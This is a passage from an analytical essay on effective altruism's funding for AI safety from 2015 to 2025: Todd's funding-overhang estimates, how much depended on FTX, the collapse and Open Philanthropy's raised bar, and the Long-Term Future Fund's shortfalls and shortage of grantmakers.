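| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3 billion | About $100 million a year, converted to a lump sum |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2 billion | Rough guess |
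| Founders Pledge members | $0.8 billion | A quarter of the amount pledged |
| Giving What We Can members | $0.5 billion | Pledges, assuming that 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | $0.5 billion | Rough guess |
| Total | $46.1 billion | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

Todd thought committed funds had totalled about $10 billion in 2015, which implies 4.6-fold growth. He put the growth rate at 37 per cent a year over five years, but the period was closer to six years, which gives about 29 per cent. Spending had grown more slowly, at about 21 per cent a year, to roughly $420 million. That was less than 1 per cent of the committed funds. The median answer at a 2020 meeting of effective altruist leaders had been that donors should give away 3 per cent a year.

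For the number of people in the movement, Todd relied on the research group Rethink Priorities, which had used the movement's 2019 survey to estimate that there were 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000. Only about 2,300 of them were highly engaged. Repeating the method with the 2020 survey gave 7,400 active members, a rise of 14 per cent. Todd's other methods gave growth rates from zero to 30 per cent, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the number hadn't grown in 2020. Newcomers often take several years to appear in the survey, so a recent rise would be hard to see.

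All of these figures cover the whole effective altruism movement, from malaria nets to AI. In the forum discussion of *Is effective altruism growing?*, one reader asked for a similar analysis of AI safety and knew of none since 2017. Anyone who used the overhang to justify training AI safety researchers was therefore relying on a conclusion about effective altruism in general.

### How much depended on FTX

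Good Ventures and FTX's founders accounted for 85 per cent of the total. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. The founders also owned most of the company, so they couldn't sell a large share of it without driving down the price.

He illustrated the overhang with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". In 2015 there were 2,500 people and $10 billion. Employing 30 per cent of the people at $100,000 each would cost donors $75 million a year. At a 2 per cent return, the capital could produce $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year unspent. By 2021 there were 7,500 people and $50 billion. Salaries would cost $225 million a year and the capital would produce $1 billion, leaving $775 million.

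In this example, the number of people triples while the money grows fivefold. But without FTX, the amounts in Todd's table add up to $29.6 billion, three times the 2015 figure, so on these numbers money had outgrown people only because of FTX. The table below applies his method to several totals, holding the number of people at 7,500 and the return at 2 per cent.

| Scenario | Committed funds | Growth since 2015 | Left over each year |
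|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's table | $46.1 billion | 4.6 times | $697 million |
| FTX loses 80% of its value | $32.9 billion | 3.3 times | $433 million |
| No money from FTX | $29.6 billion | 3.0 times | $367 million |
| No money from FTX, and Good Ventures loses 40% | $20.6 billion | 2.1 times | $187 million |

Even the last row leaves more than the $125 million of 2015. The example makes a surplus look almost impossible to use up because it counts only the salaries of effective altruists. Donors also wanted to buy malaria nets and pay academics outside the movement, and Todd acknowledged that cash transfers to poor households could absorb billions.

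Longtermist causes, which aim to safeguard the long-run future and include AI safety and pandemic prevention, depended more on FTX. According to a reader of Todd's article, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy expected about half of its money to go to these causes, and half of the Good Ventures figure is $11.25 billion. If FTX's founders gave only to longtermist work, they would supply about 60 per cent of the two donors' combined longtermist money.

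A year later, Roman Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* updated Todd's table and estimated the total at $43 billion, give or take $15 billion. The total had barely changed, but Moskovitz's wealth had fallen considerably and FTX's had grown, so the movement relied more on FTX, the riskier of its two main donors. Estimates of Moskovitz's wealth also differed. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a forum analysis from November 2022, quotes him as saying that Bloomberg's was about right, apart from some $3 billion in foundation assets, and that Forbes', which Todd had used, was only about half as large.

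### Why a surplus seemed to justify recruitment

A funder with more money than it can use well gives up little by spending some of it on recruitment, such as courses or scholarships. Because one more dollar buys less progress than before (*m* has fallen), the most the funder should pay for another worker (*R*) has risen.

In July 2022 Todd put rough numbers on this, guessing that the funding bar for longtermist work had fallen from about 10 units in 2015 to 2, then risen to 3. A worker who did as much good in a year as $200,000 spent at the 2015 bar would then be worth $1 million a year at a bar of 2, and $667,000 at a bar of 3. These units are guesswork, whereas GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in global health, and its bar had only fallen from 10 times the value of cash transfers to 7, then risen to 8. The argument was therefore strongest for longtermist work, where cost-effectiveness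 was measured least well.

The case also depends on how long recruits stay. Todd thought a typical member's work was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year. Over 20 remaining years of work, after allowing for dropouts, each member's work would be worth $1 million to $10 million, though he noted that a few outliers accounted for much of this value. A funder who believed even the lower figure could spend tens of thousands of dollars on a promising student and expect a much larger return.

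In the forum discussion, Todd also estimated what earlier recruitment had achieved. He guessed that formal movement-building cost $50 million in 2020 and about $250 million over the decade, assuming spending had risen in a straight line from zero in 2010. At $50,000 per worker a year, this came to 5,000 years of work. He gave these efforts a third of the credit for the movement's growth. On that basis, he calculated that they had raised $60 for every dollar spent and 29 years of future work for every year of work put in. He described the calculation as "probably overoptimistic".

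The 29 to 1 ratio is more optimistic than Todd intended. He gave recruiters a third of the credit for the money but all the credit for the 7,300 new people. If they get a third of the credit for both, each year invested brought in just under ten years of work. Counting only the 2,300 highly engaged members reduces this to about three years. Counting only the roughly 650 people who, by Todd's estimate, worked at effective altruist organisations in 2019 reduces it to slightly less than one. That last count leaves out people doing useful work in governments, universities and companies. Recruitment may still have been a very good investment, but the 29 to 1 ratio is too optimistic to base a budget on.

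The $60 figure measures recruits by the money they brought in, even though the reason for recruiting was that more money had become less useful. FTX's founders also accounted for more than a third of the $60.

### Four doubts about the argument

Some recruits would have turned up without encouragement. Todd's one-third credit was an assumption, and there was little evidence to check it against. *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* pointed out that public interest in the movement had been roughly flat since 2015, even though several organisations had been paying to make it grow. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd replied that such data showed only how many people were first hearing of the movement, and that the number of highly engaged people mattered more. This is a fair answer to the charge of stagnation, but it doesn't show that spending more would bring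 in many more capable people, which funders needed to know.

Training people also takes time. In 2020 Todd told his colleague Arden Koehler that fellowships could bring in more safety researchers but would take a while. The average member of the movement was 29, and for every person trying to have an immediate impact, about two were building skills and credentials for later.

This delay matters more in AI safety than in most fields. One commenter on Todd's 2021 article thought there was an even chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, would arrive by 2030. If it did, a student recruited in 2021 who needed three years of training would have about six years of useful work left rather than twenty. Short timelines therefore favoured spending on people who could start work almost at once, such as experienced engineers, over undergraduates. They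 were also a reason to spend quickly, and the commenter suggested giving away at least 10 per cent of the committed funds each year.

The number of jobs was also a limit. Todd counted about 40 suitable openings on his organisation's job board in two months, or perhaps 240 a year. He estimated that about 1,000 early-career members were looking for this kind of work, and that the number of active members was rising by about 900 a year. Koehler and colleagues report Todd's view that the best applicant for a job might have twice the impact of the marginal one. If so, half of the best applicant's work is a net gain even if someone else would have filled the post. An average recruit who displaces an equally good applicant adds nothing until employers create more posts.

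Todd's article implied that the overhang was a strong argument for finding founders and managers, but a much weaker one for recruiting students. He most wanted researchers with ideas for big projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could assess them. He would typically have preferred one more such person to a donor giving at least $3 million a year, and often to one giving over $10 million. He valued supporting staff at $400,000 to $4 million a year, but said the number of supporting jobs depended on how many leaders there were to create them.

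The link between the two was the hope that some of the students would become leaders. Todd wrote in the discussion that it might be even more pressing to reach twice as many people and "find a bunch of founders among them". This could work over a decade, and it is a reasonable way to look for rare talent if nobody can identify it in advance. In the meantime, it increases competition for junior jobs. After 2023, people in AI safety commonly complained of a shortage of senior staff alongside a surplus of trainees.

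Finally, funders could have raised salaries. Several readers asked why they didn't, given how much Todd said a worker was worth. He thought that doubling pay might bring in only 10 per cent more people. An employer with ten staff on $100,000 each would then spend an extra $1.2 million a year to gain one more employee, which makes almost any recruitment programme look cheap. If a 20 per cent rise were enough to gain that employee, the extra cost would be $320,000 a year.

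Todd based his view largely on hiring at 80,000 Hours, where pay rarely seemed to decide whether candidates joined or went to another organisation. That sample leaves out people who never applied because of the pay. One critic argued that if members cared so little about money, far more of those with good salaries would give away half their income. Todd accepted that some organisations were probably paying too little. He also worried about the publicity if charities paid ordinary staff $200,000, but funders still spent heavily on students.

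### What the money bought

Spending on AI safety in these years is hard to separate from spending on general outreach. Todd's $50 million figure for 2020 included the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which recruited for the movement as a whole, and most of the budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, which researched risks from AI. The figure therefore overstates what donors spent on outreach, and it does not show how much they spent on training AI safety researchers.

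Open Philanthropy's effective altruism grant programme aimed to introduce people to the movement, guide them and "generally grow and empower" the community. In July 2021 it invited proposals for new outreach projects. Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship specifically for AI, a clearer case of paying to enlarge the field.

Open Philanthropy's overall giving grew quickly, though most of the growth can't be counted as field-building. From 2017 it held its grants at $200 million to $300 million a year while it took stock and built up its staff. By August 2022 it had given out $500 million that year, according to a report cited in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). Its largest area was global health.

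Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave to longtermist causes through a new funder, the FTX Future Fund. It planned to grant at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* cites Forbes as reporting that the FTX Foundation gave $160 million. The fund gave part of its money through regrantors, people outside the fund whom it trusted to recommend grants, so that more than one small group would decide which ideas received support.

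Even so, the Future Fund rejected more than 95 per cent of the applications to an open call in 2022. That figure alone can't show whether the fund had too few good proposals, too few staff or a high bar.

Some of the most visible spending was on young people. The Atlas Fellowship offered $50,000 scholarships that winners could spend however they liked. Each was equal to half the annual salary of a worker in Todd's example. Retreats cost much less per person. Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, used $200 as an illustrative cost of sending a newcomer to an introductory retreat.

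*The 3rd wave of EA is coming* described a culture moving from cost-efficiency to ambition, because grantmakers seemed to lack projects more than money. Todd wanted people to think of projects that could use $100 million a year, when most of the movement's organisations could use no more than tens of millions.

### The objections of spring 2022

Some people had worried from the start about the effects of talking about abundant money. One commenter on Todd's 2021 article feared that readers would remember the headline but forget the warnings about cryptocurrency, then make choices that left them worse off if the money disappeared. The commenter also thought that small organisations might find it harder to raise money once donors believed that billionaires had everything covered. Todd agreed that these risks were real but worried more that people would be too unambitious.

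By March 2022 the unease was widespread. A popular forum post that month was titled *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, and another in April warned that free spending might damage the movement's image and judgement. *The Vultures Are Circling*, also from April, was the bluntest. Its pseudonymous writer, CitizenTen, complained that the movement was starting to attract "the resume padders, the career optimizers" (quoted in Longterm Wiki). CitizenTen had heard of online groups devoted to gaming grant applications, and thought a scholarship worth more than most adults earned in a year was bound to encourage cheating. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, published in December 2025, looks back on these posts and describes a community that was only just starting to come to terms with its money when FTX failed.

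CitizenTen's evidence was hearsay, but the worry about incentives exposes a tension in the overhang argument. Todd had argued in 2015 that donors who can't judge research need people who already care about the problem. When the work was badly paid, willingness to do it was some evidence of caring. Generous offers such as a $50,000 scholarship also attract people who mainly want the money, which makes it harder for donors who can't judge the research to identify the people they are trying to recruit.

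### MacAskill's defence

MacAskill answered the critics in an essay on 10 May 2022. He was an adviser on the Future Fund's team, so he was defending spending he had a part in. He recalled the Centre for Effective Altruism's first office, in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, where staff started on £15,000 a year and had baguettes and hummus for lunch every day. He missed those days but thought frugality had become less important than saving time and finding projects that could grow.

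The essay warns that the movement could do harm with its money or achieve too little by being timid. MacAskill thought the second was more likely, partly because people are blamed for bad projects but not for organisations they never founded. Spending well was also hard work. At a 5 per cent return, the movement's assets would produce about $2 billion a year. Even if the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022, he calculated, that would be $1.2 billion less than the return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang. But much of that wealth was FTX equity, which Todd had described as hard to sell, so the "return" was largely a rise in paper value that nobody could have spent.

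On recruitment, MacAskill estimated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. This is higher than Todd's 60 to 1 mainly because MacAskill did not discount the credit given to formal outreach. He thought the ratio looked very good even without FTX, and that fundraising might be less than half of what outreach had achieved. He also argued that a $200 retreat place would pay for itself if it had a one in 500,000 chance of producing someone who gave away $100 million. The arithmetic is correct, but at such odds almost any expense looks justified. The example also again values a recruit as a donor, when donors were supposed to be the less scarce resource.

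His best argument was about learning by trying. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The other goes to a project that turns out to be able to use $100 million and do 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's weakest current grants. The funder has spent $10 million on the grants and gains the equivalent of $20 million by expanding that project. It would break even with one success in 200 grants, so a high failure rate does not prove waste, which is a sensible reply to people who judged the new programmes by their worst grants. The argument works only if the funder can tell which project succeeded and still has $100 million to expand it.

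MacAskill conceded that luxury puts off idealistic students, and that they are right to be suspicious, because living cheaply is a hard-to-fake signal of commitment. He also worried that people would come to believe whatever helped them get grants, and that mediocre projects would continue when they ought to close. He proposed taking spending seriously, increasing the number of independent funders, praising organisations that shut down after disappointing results, and taking more care over appearances. He gave Bankman-Fried, who drove a Toyota Corolla, as an example of the right attitude.

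One reader thought MacAskill had missed the biggest danger, deception. The reader predicted that within five years some people would work full-time on getting money or status from the movement's leaders, as already happened around other billionaires. Older members trusted one another because they had joined when there was little to gain, but that reason for trust didn't apply to people who arrived in 2022. MacAskill had suggested managing the risk of harmful projects through frequent communication and feedback, which does little against people who set out to deceive. The reader also pointed out that donors might withdraw their names and money if they saw others using them badly.

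Two days after MacAskill's essay appeared, Hawking (2022) criticised how the movement was recruiting, in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. The post received slightly more votes than MacAskill's.

### Todd drops the word "overhang"

By the time Todd (2022) wrote *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, share and cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and people who had heard about an overhang in 2021 were asking where it had gone. Todd recommended dropping the term, which he had helped to popularise, because it suggested that there was a correct amount of money and that any more was useless. He preferred to say that the funding bar had gone up or down, since more money always helps but helps less as the total grows.

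Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, replied that the term could still be useful. He described one flow of people willing to do projects and another of money available to pay for them. When the two are roughly balanced, increasing either has some effect. In an overhang, the flow of money exceeds the flow of people, which doesn't imply that money has become worthless. Todd's version is more precise only if someone can measure the bar, which nobody had done for AI safety.

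Todd kept his main conclusion. He thought a twofold change in the bar rarely affected a decision, but a fivefold or tenfold change often did. He guessed that the bar had fallen fivefold between 2015 and 2021 and then risen by half, so funders still had good reason to spend more on people than in 2015.

A commenter noticed that 80,000 Hours tended to promote a simple idea, such as earning to give or talent gaps, and later warn that people had taken it too far. Todd replied that this case was less serious, because he didn't think anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the word "overhang". He may be right about careers, but an organisation that hired staff or signed a lease because it expected money to stay plentiful took a similar risk.

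In May 2022, MacAskill wrote that GiveWell would have more money than it could use even if it lowered its funding bar from eight to five times the value of cash transfers. But by August, *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) reported that GiveWell no longer expected to be able to fund all the cost-effective opportunities it would find. The Future Fund continued to promise grants until November, when FTX collapsed and the fund's team resigned. The team warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of those grants, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

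## November 2022 to early 2025: grants cut back and money said to be short

When FTX failed in November 2022, longtermist projects lost the money its founders were already giving them and the larger sums they had expected. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* gives a rough guess that 50 to 80 per cent of the FTX Foundation's $160 million in grants, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an informal survey from October 2023, put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected before the collapse.

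By the following summer, people were hearing that AI safety lacked money, after years of hearing that it lacked researchers. The effect of the loss on the field depended largely on how quickly Open Philanthropy decided to spend the billions of dollars it still had.

### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth, and hoped to resume in about a month. It had no money in FTX, but it expected to turn down a larger share of proposals because many of FTX's grantees would probably approach it, its own capital had shrunk with the stock market, and the longtermist community was still growing. It honoured existing commitments and kept making urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people who had lost FTX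 funding to apply, but promised them no special treatment.

The pause ended around the turn of the year, and in January 2023 Open Philanthropy explained how it had set the new bar. Team leaders ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. Roughly, they ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Staff then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to a given tier. They decided to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

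By dollar value, about 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have reached the fourth tier, and about 70 per cent the fifth. Open Philanthropy suggested 55 per cent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still have passed. By that estimate, nearly half of the money had gone to grants it would no longer make. It did not think those grants had been bad, and it expected its total longtermist funding to stay level or rise.

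Open Philanthropy derived the bar from a spending rate because it didn't trust the several estimates it had seen of the value per dollar of present and future grants enough to act on them. It asked how much it could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, spending about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and 5.5 per cent would exhaust it in 50. Spending slightly under 5 per cent could continue for ever. Under the new policy, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before it was on course to run out within about 20 years. That implies the policy set annual spending at about 4 per cent, a rate at which the capital would keep growing.

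So the largest funder was saving money for later, not running out of it, because it assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than its capital over the next few years. Several readers questioned this. One commenter on the November announcement wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year, and another argued that a funder who can foresee its bar falling should lower it immediately. A reader of the January post asked whether 20 to 50 years was too cautious when many people had come to expect advanced AI sooner. This last objection is the strongest, because money saved for 2043 is of little use to someone who expects the decisive events by 2033. Open Philanthropy called the exercise "very messy" and planned to improve on it.

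### The same applicants under a higher bar

Suppose a funder has been giving $100 million to a hundred projects, and then adopts a bar that only $55 million of those grants would pass. Another funder has just collapsed, and $45 million of its grants pass the same bar, so the first funder takes them on and still spends $100 million. But the projects that used to receive the first funder's other $45 million, which it considered good enough a year earlier, are now looking for money, although the people running them are as able as before.

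By the marginal test, this is a real change. The overhang argument now applies in reverse, because when funders have less money, the most they should pay for one more worker falls, even if that worker is as productive as before. The field can therefore go from being short of people to being short of money within weeks, without any change in the number or quality of researchers.

The same effect can be seen on individual applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which relies on donations and makes mostly small grants, many in AI safety. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold. The fund says this threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. An application averaging 2.7 would have been funded in June 2023 but not in August.

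Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a typical borderline case. A recent graduate of a leading university wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a research project. A fairly prominent researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the idea, but the fund's managers don't find it compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have been just above the funding bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. A rejected applicant might reasonably conclude that the field had run out of money, although the managers would have had the same doubts about the proposal earlier and might have funded it anyway.

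### Wentworth announces a reversal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose work the LTFF was funding, made the best-known statement of the new view in July 2023. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023), he wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked people and projects to fund, but that this had reversed "within the past month or two".

Wentworth said his evidence was mostly word of mouth. He had heard that the LTFF couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make, and that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that Lightspeed had about 600 applications for roughly $5 million, or about $8,300 per application, and that the Nonlinear Network, which passed applications to several donors at once, had about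 500. It also notes that these figures don't prove a funding gap, because nobody had published how many of the rejected applications were good enough to fund.

Wentworth advised people with money to give it now, and thought earning to give might become useful again if the shortage lasted. He also thought grants for recruiting and training junior people made "a lot less sense right now". This would reverse the 2021 argument that surplus money was the reason to spend more on recruits. But a funder who trains someone in 2023 needs money for that person's salary in 2024 and later, so the decision depends more on the future funding bar than on the current one. Wentworth said he didn't know whether the shortage was temporary.

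Some of the replies to Wentworth came from people looking for money themselves. Someone from FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, said it could definitely use more funding but would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person earn to give. They added that the difference in value between the two had become much smaller, and that donating might now be better for people with high earning potential and limited aptitude for safety work. 80,000 Hours' second definition of a talent constraint uses the same comparison, and by that definition FAR AI was still short of people.

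Another commenter thought FTX had left behind more applicants as well as less money. Its low bar for grants and the promise of more money had encouraged people to start projects and join the field. When FTX failed, some of its promised grants never arrived, and some organisations avoided spending what they had received in case they had to return it. These people all went to the remaining funders in the first half of 2023. If this is right, the programmes and grants funded by the surplus helped cause the later shortage.

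*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* adds that demand for money would have grown anyway. By rough estimates, the field had grown from about 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. Funders also had a clearer idea of what to support, such as tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, and governments had begun to take an interest.

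### How much less money was there?

In July 2023, Stephen McAleese estimated that the major effective altruist funders would give about 30 per cent less to AI safety that year than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* questioned the size of the fall, because the estimate seemed to leave out some of Open Philanthropy's likely spending, but agreed that the total would probably be lower. McAleese made his projection halfway through the year, so it is weak evidence of how much money the field received.

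Not every funder was cutting back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, gave about $18 million to longtermist work in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, and was expected to give another $9 million to $21 million in the second half. Several new grantmakers had also appeared, though some were distributing money from existing donors. Tallinn, for example, was the main funder of Lightspeed.

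A commenter on Wentworth's post concluded that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations were. The commenter calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent over $70 million on 53 AI safety grants in 2022, an average of about $1.3 million, while the LTFF had spent about $5 million on 135 grants, an average of $38,000. Since a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one, the commenter thought an established organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. People paid to do independent research make up a large share of posters on the forums where this debate took place, which may have made the shortage look more general than it was.

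### What the Long-Term Future Fund needed

The LTFF published the most detailed case for a shortage. In an appeal for donations, Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), and his colleague Caleb Parikh estimated that the fund needed $1 million a month for grants, or $6.2 million over six months including $200,000 for running costs. They expected about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 donated, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a shortfall of $4.1 million. The fund's reserves, including explicit promises of more money, were only about $1 million.

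Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, had estimated a suitable bar for grants after November 2022 by looking at other funders' gaps and resources. Funding everything above that bar would cost $1 million a month. At the older, lower bar, the fund would have needed more.

The Long-Term Future Fund ranked six months of real applications by score and blended some of them into fictional examples to show donors what their money would fund. Each row in the table gives a grant that the fund would probably make at that budget but not at the budget in the row above.

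| Raised over six months | Score needed | Example of an additional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted machine-learning graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
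| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to try a new research area after an earlier grant produced little |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially valuable |

These examples support the claim of a shortage up to about $5 million. A funder that has to refuse a gifted graduate with a senior collaborator loses useful work. The last two rows look much more like the grants that critics of free spending complained about in 2022. The fund warned that its scores were precise only near the threshold and that the examples left out much of what it knew about applicants. It also had an interest in choosing appealing examples, although it selected the underlying applications at random.

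The managers disagreed about how much was worth raising. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about anything beyond roughly $2 million. Many of the urgent applications came from people who had started research on SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and wanted money to continue. Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. In these cases training had produced people whom grantmakers wanted to support, but there was not enough money to fund their next step.

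Open Philanthropy had helped to create the gap. It supplied about 40 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022. In August 2023 Parikh, writing as calebp, announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with the matching offer, worth up to $3.5 million over six months. Both sides wanted the LTFF to be more independent, so that small projects would rely less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The new offer could have exceeded the old share of about $2.5 million (40 per cent of $6.2 million), but the fund would get the full amount only if other donors gave $1.75 million, more than twice what it expected from them.

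By 13 September, Linch reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. This was enough for about $550,000 a month, and he no longer considered the fund "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. By 21 December donors had used up the whole match, according to an update to calebp's announcement. That implies the fund raised at least $5.25 million in about four months, 85 per cent of its original target.

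The shortage was therefore severe, but a public appeal relieved much of it within months. Parikh seems to have expected it to ease. He guessed that $100 now was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later, because he had unusually good applications waiting and thought larger donors would arrive by the end of the year. One reader found this hard to believe and asked why the fund didn't pay researchers half their grants now and the rest later. Zhang replied that researchers would spend much of a three-month grant looking for their next job, and that some would go to companies or universities instead. He also wasn't sure he agreed with Parikh's numbers.

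The relief was incomplete. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional versions of the most promising applications it had recently rejected for lack of money, all very close to its funding bar. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published in 2024, described more borderline cases, some narrowly rejected and others narrowly accepted. Because the list mixes the two, donors can use it to judge roughly what additional money would fund, but not how many good projects went unfunded.

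### Too few people to make the grants

Many applicants also complained that the LTFF took too long to reply. Bergal explained why when she stepped down as chair. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. According to Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's managers mostly worked 3 to 10 hours a week around other jobs, and often left to concentrate on those jobs. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF and three other funds, had one full-time employee.

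Bergal blamed herself for part of the problem. She had replaced three application rounds a year with a system that let people apply at any time, which brought in projects that other funders missed but gave part-time managers hundreds of separate deadlines. New managers needed more of her help, so turnover made her a bottleneck. The median wait for a decision was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. FTX's collapse added applications and made each decision harder, while one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath.

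Her figures also show that the fund accepted 16 per cent of applications in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2022 to 2023. Most of the later period came before or soon after the crash, so this rise doesn't contradict the appeal for money. It does mean, however, that the overworked managers increased their approvals faster than applications grew. Bergal's account is good evidence of delay and unreliability, but it can't explain why the fund refused projects that its managers had assessed and wanted to support, which was the subject of the appeal.

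Bergal had found it hard to recruit managers, especially for technical alignment, and wasn't convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking. A former manager who commented on Bergal's *Reflections* thought the fund had searched too narrowly. The commenter favoured recruiting people with more time and less expertise, and giving them better training and supervision. On this view, the shortage of grantmakers resulted partly from the fund's own requirements.

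In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised jobs across its catastrophic risk teams and said it had turned down potentially promising grants because nobody had time to investigate them. It also thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars that more staff time could redirect. It said there were more opportunities and less total money than in 2022. Open Philanthropy considered the shortages of staff time and money compatible, and gave an example of how one can substitute for the other. If an investigator correctly stops a worthless $200,000 grant, the funder is as well off as if someone had donated $200,000.

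Technical AI safety was the worst affected area. Ajeya Cotra, who ran it, wrote in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* that the three people who had handled these grants all left for other roles in 2021, and colleagues divided the work. Cotra started making grants in late 2022 and spent her first months on people who had lost FTX funding. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023, and thought the total could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff.

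Cotra added, however, that both figures were considerably higher than in the several years before, when Open Philanthropy had more people working on the area. A few large grants can move a lot of money without much staff time, and the need to rescue FTX's grantees may have sped up grantmaking. So spending doesn't simply rise and fall with the number of grantmakers, although that number may well determine which projects get considered, and new groups without a track record are the most likely to lose out.

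Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, pointed to shortages of grantmakers and good projects rather than money. A forum writer had complained that Open Philanthropy gave surprisingly little support to technical safety. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held it back too much over the previous year or two, partly because it had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. He also said that his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found.

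The second point suggests that money alone was not holding back technical research. Open Philanthropy had money for this area and wanted to spend more, but couldn't find many projects that were ready. Still, Favaloro did not say how widely his colleagues had searched or how high a standard he meant by "excellent". Funders usually already support the projects that are easiest to find. A researcher with a good idea but no organisation isn't ready for a grant, and may need a grantmaker's help to become ready. In such cases, the shortage of ready projects was partly another result of the shortage of grantmakers.

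Favaloro was also discussing a different kind of work from the LTFF. His team was looking for technical projects that met Open Philanthropy's standard, while the LTFF mostly received requests from individuals for a few months' pay. There could easily have been too few such projects and also too little money for the individuals' requests. On Open Philanthropy's policy side, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that its funding, staff and knowledge were all limited, and that like most funders it declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across.

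### Gaps left by one donor

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and it still planned to increase its giving in the remaining areas. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise and for not anticipating it better.

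Even a 5 per cent cut could remove most of the income of a group that depended on Good Ventures. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2015 that AI safety needed people more than money, now made a case for donating in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025). He first posted the piece in December 2024, and 80,000 Hours republished it the following month. Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. He listed areas that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, which includes the forum LessWrong and the research institute MIRI.

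Other groups lacked Open Philanthropy's money for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Some organisations fell below its funding bar, though Todd thought a few of those might deserve support anyway. He also suspected that Open Philanthropy was giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because it had struggled to hire for that area.

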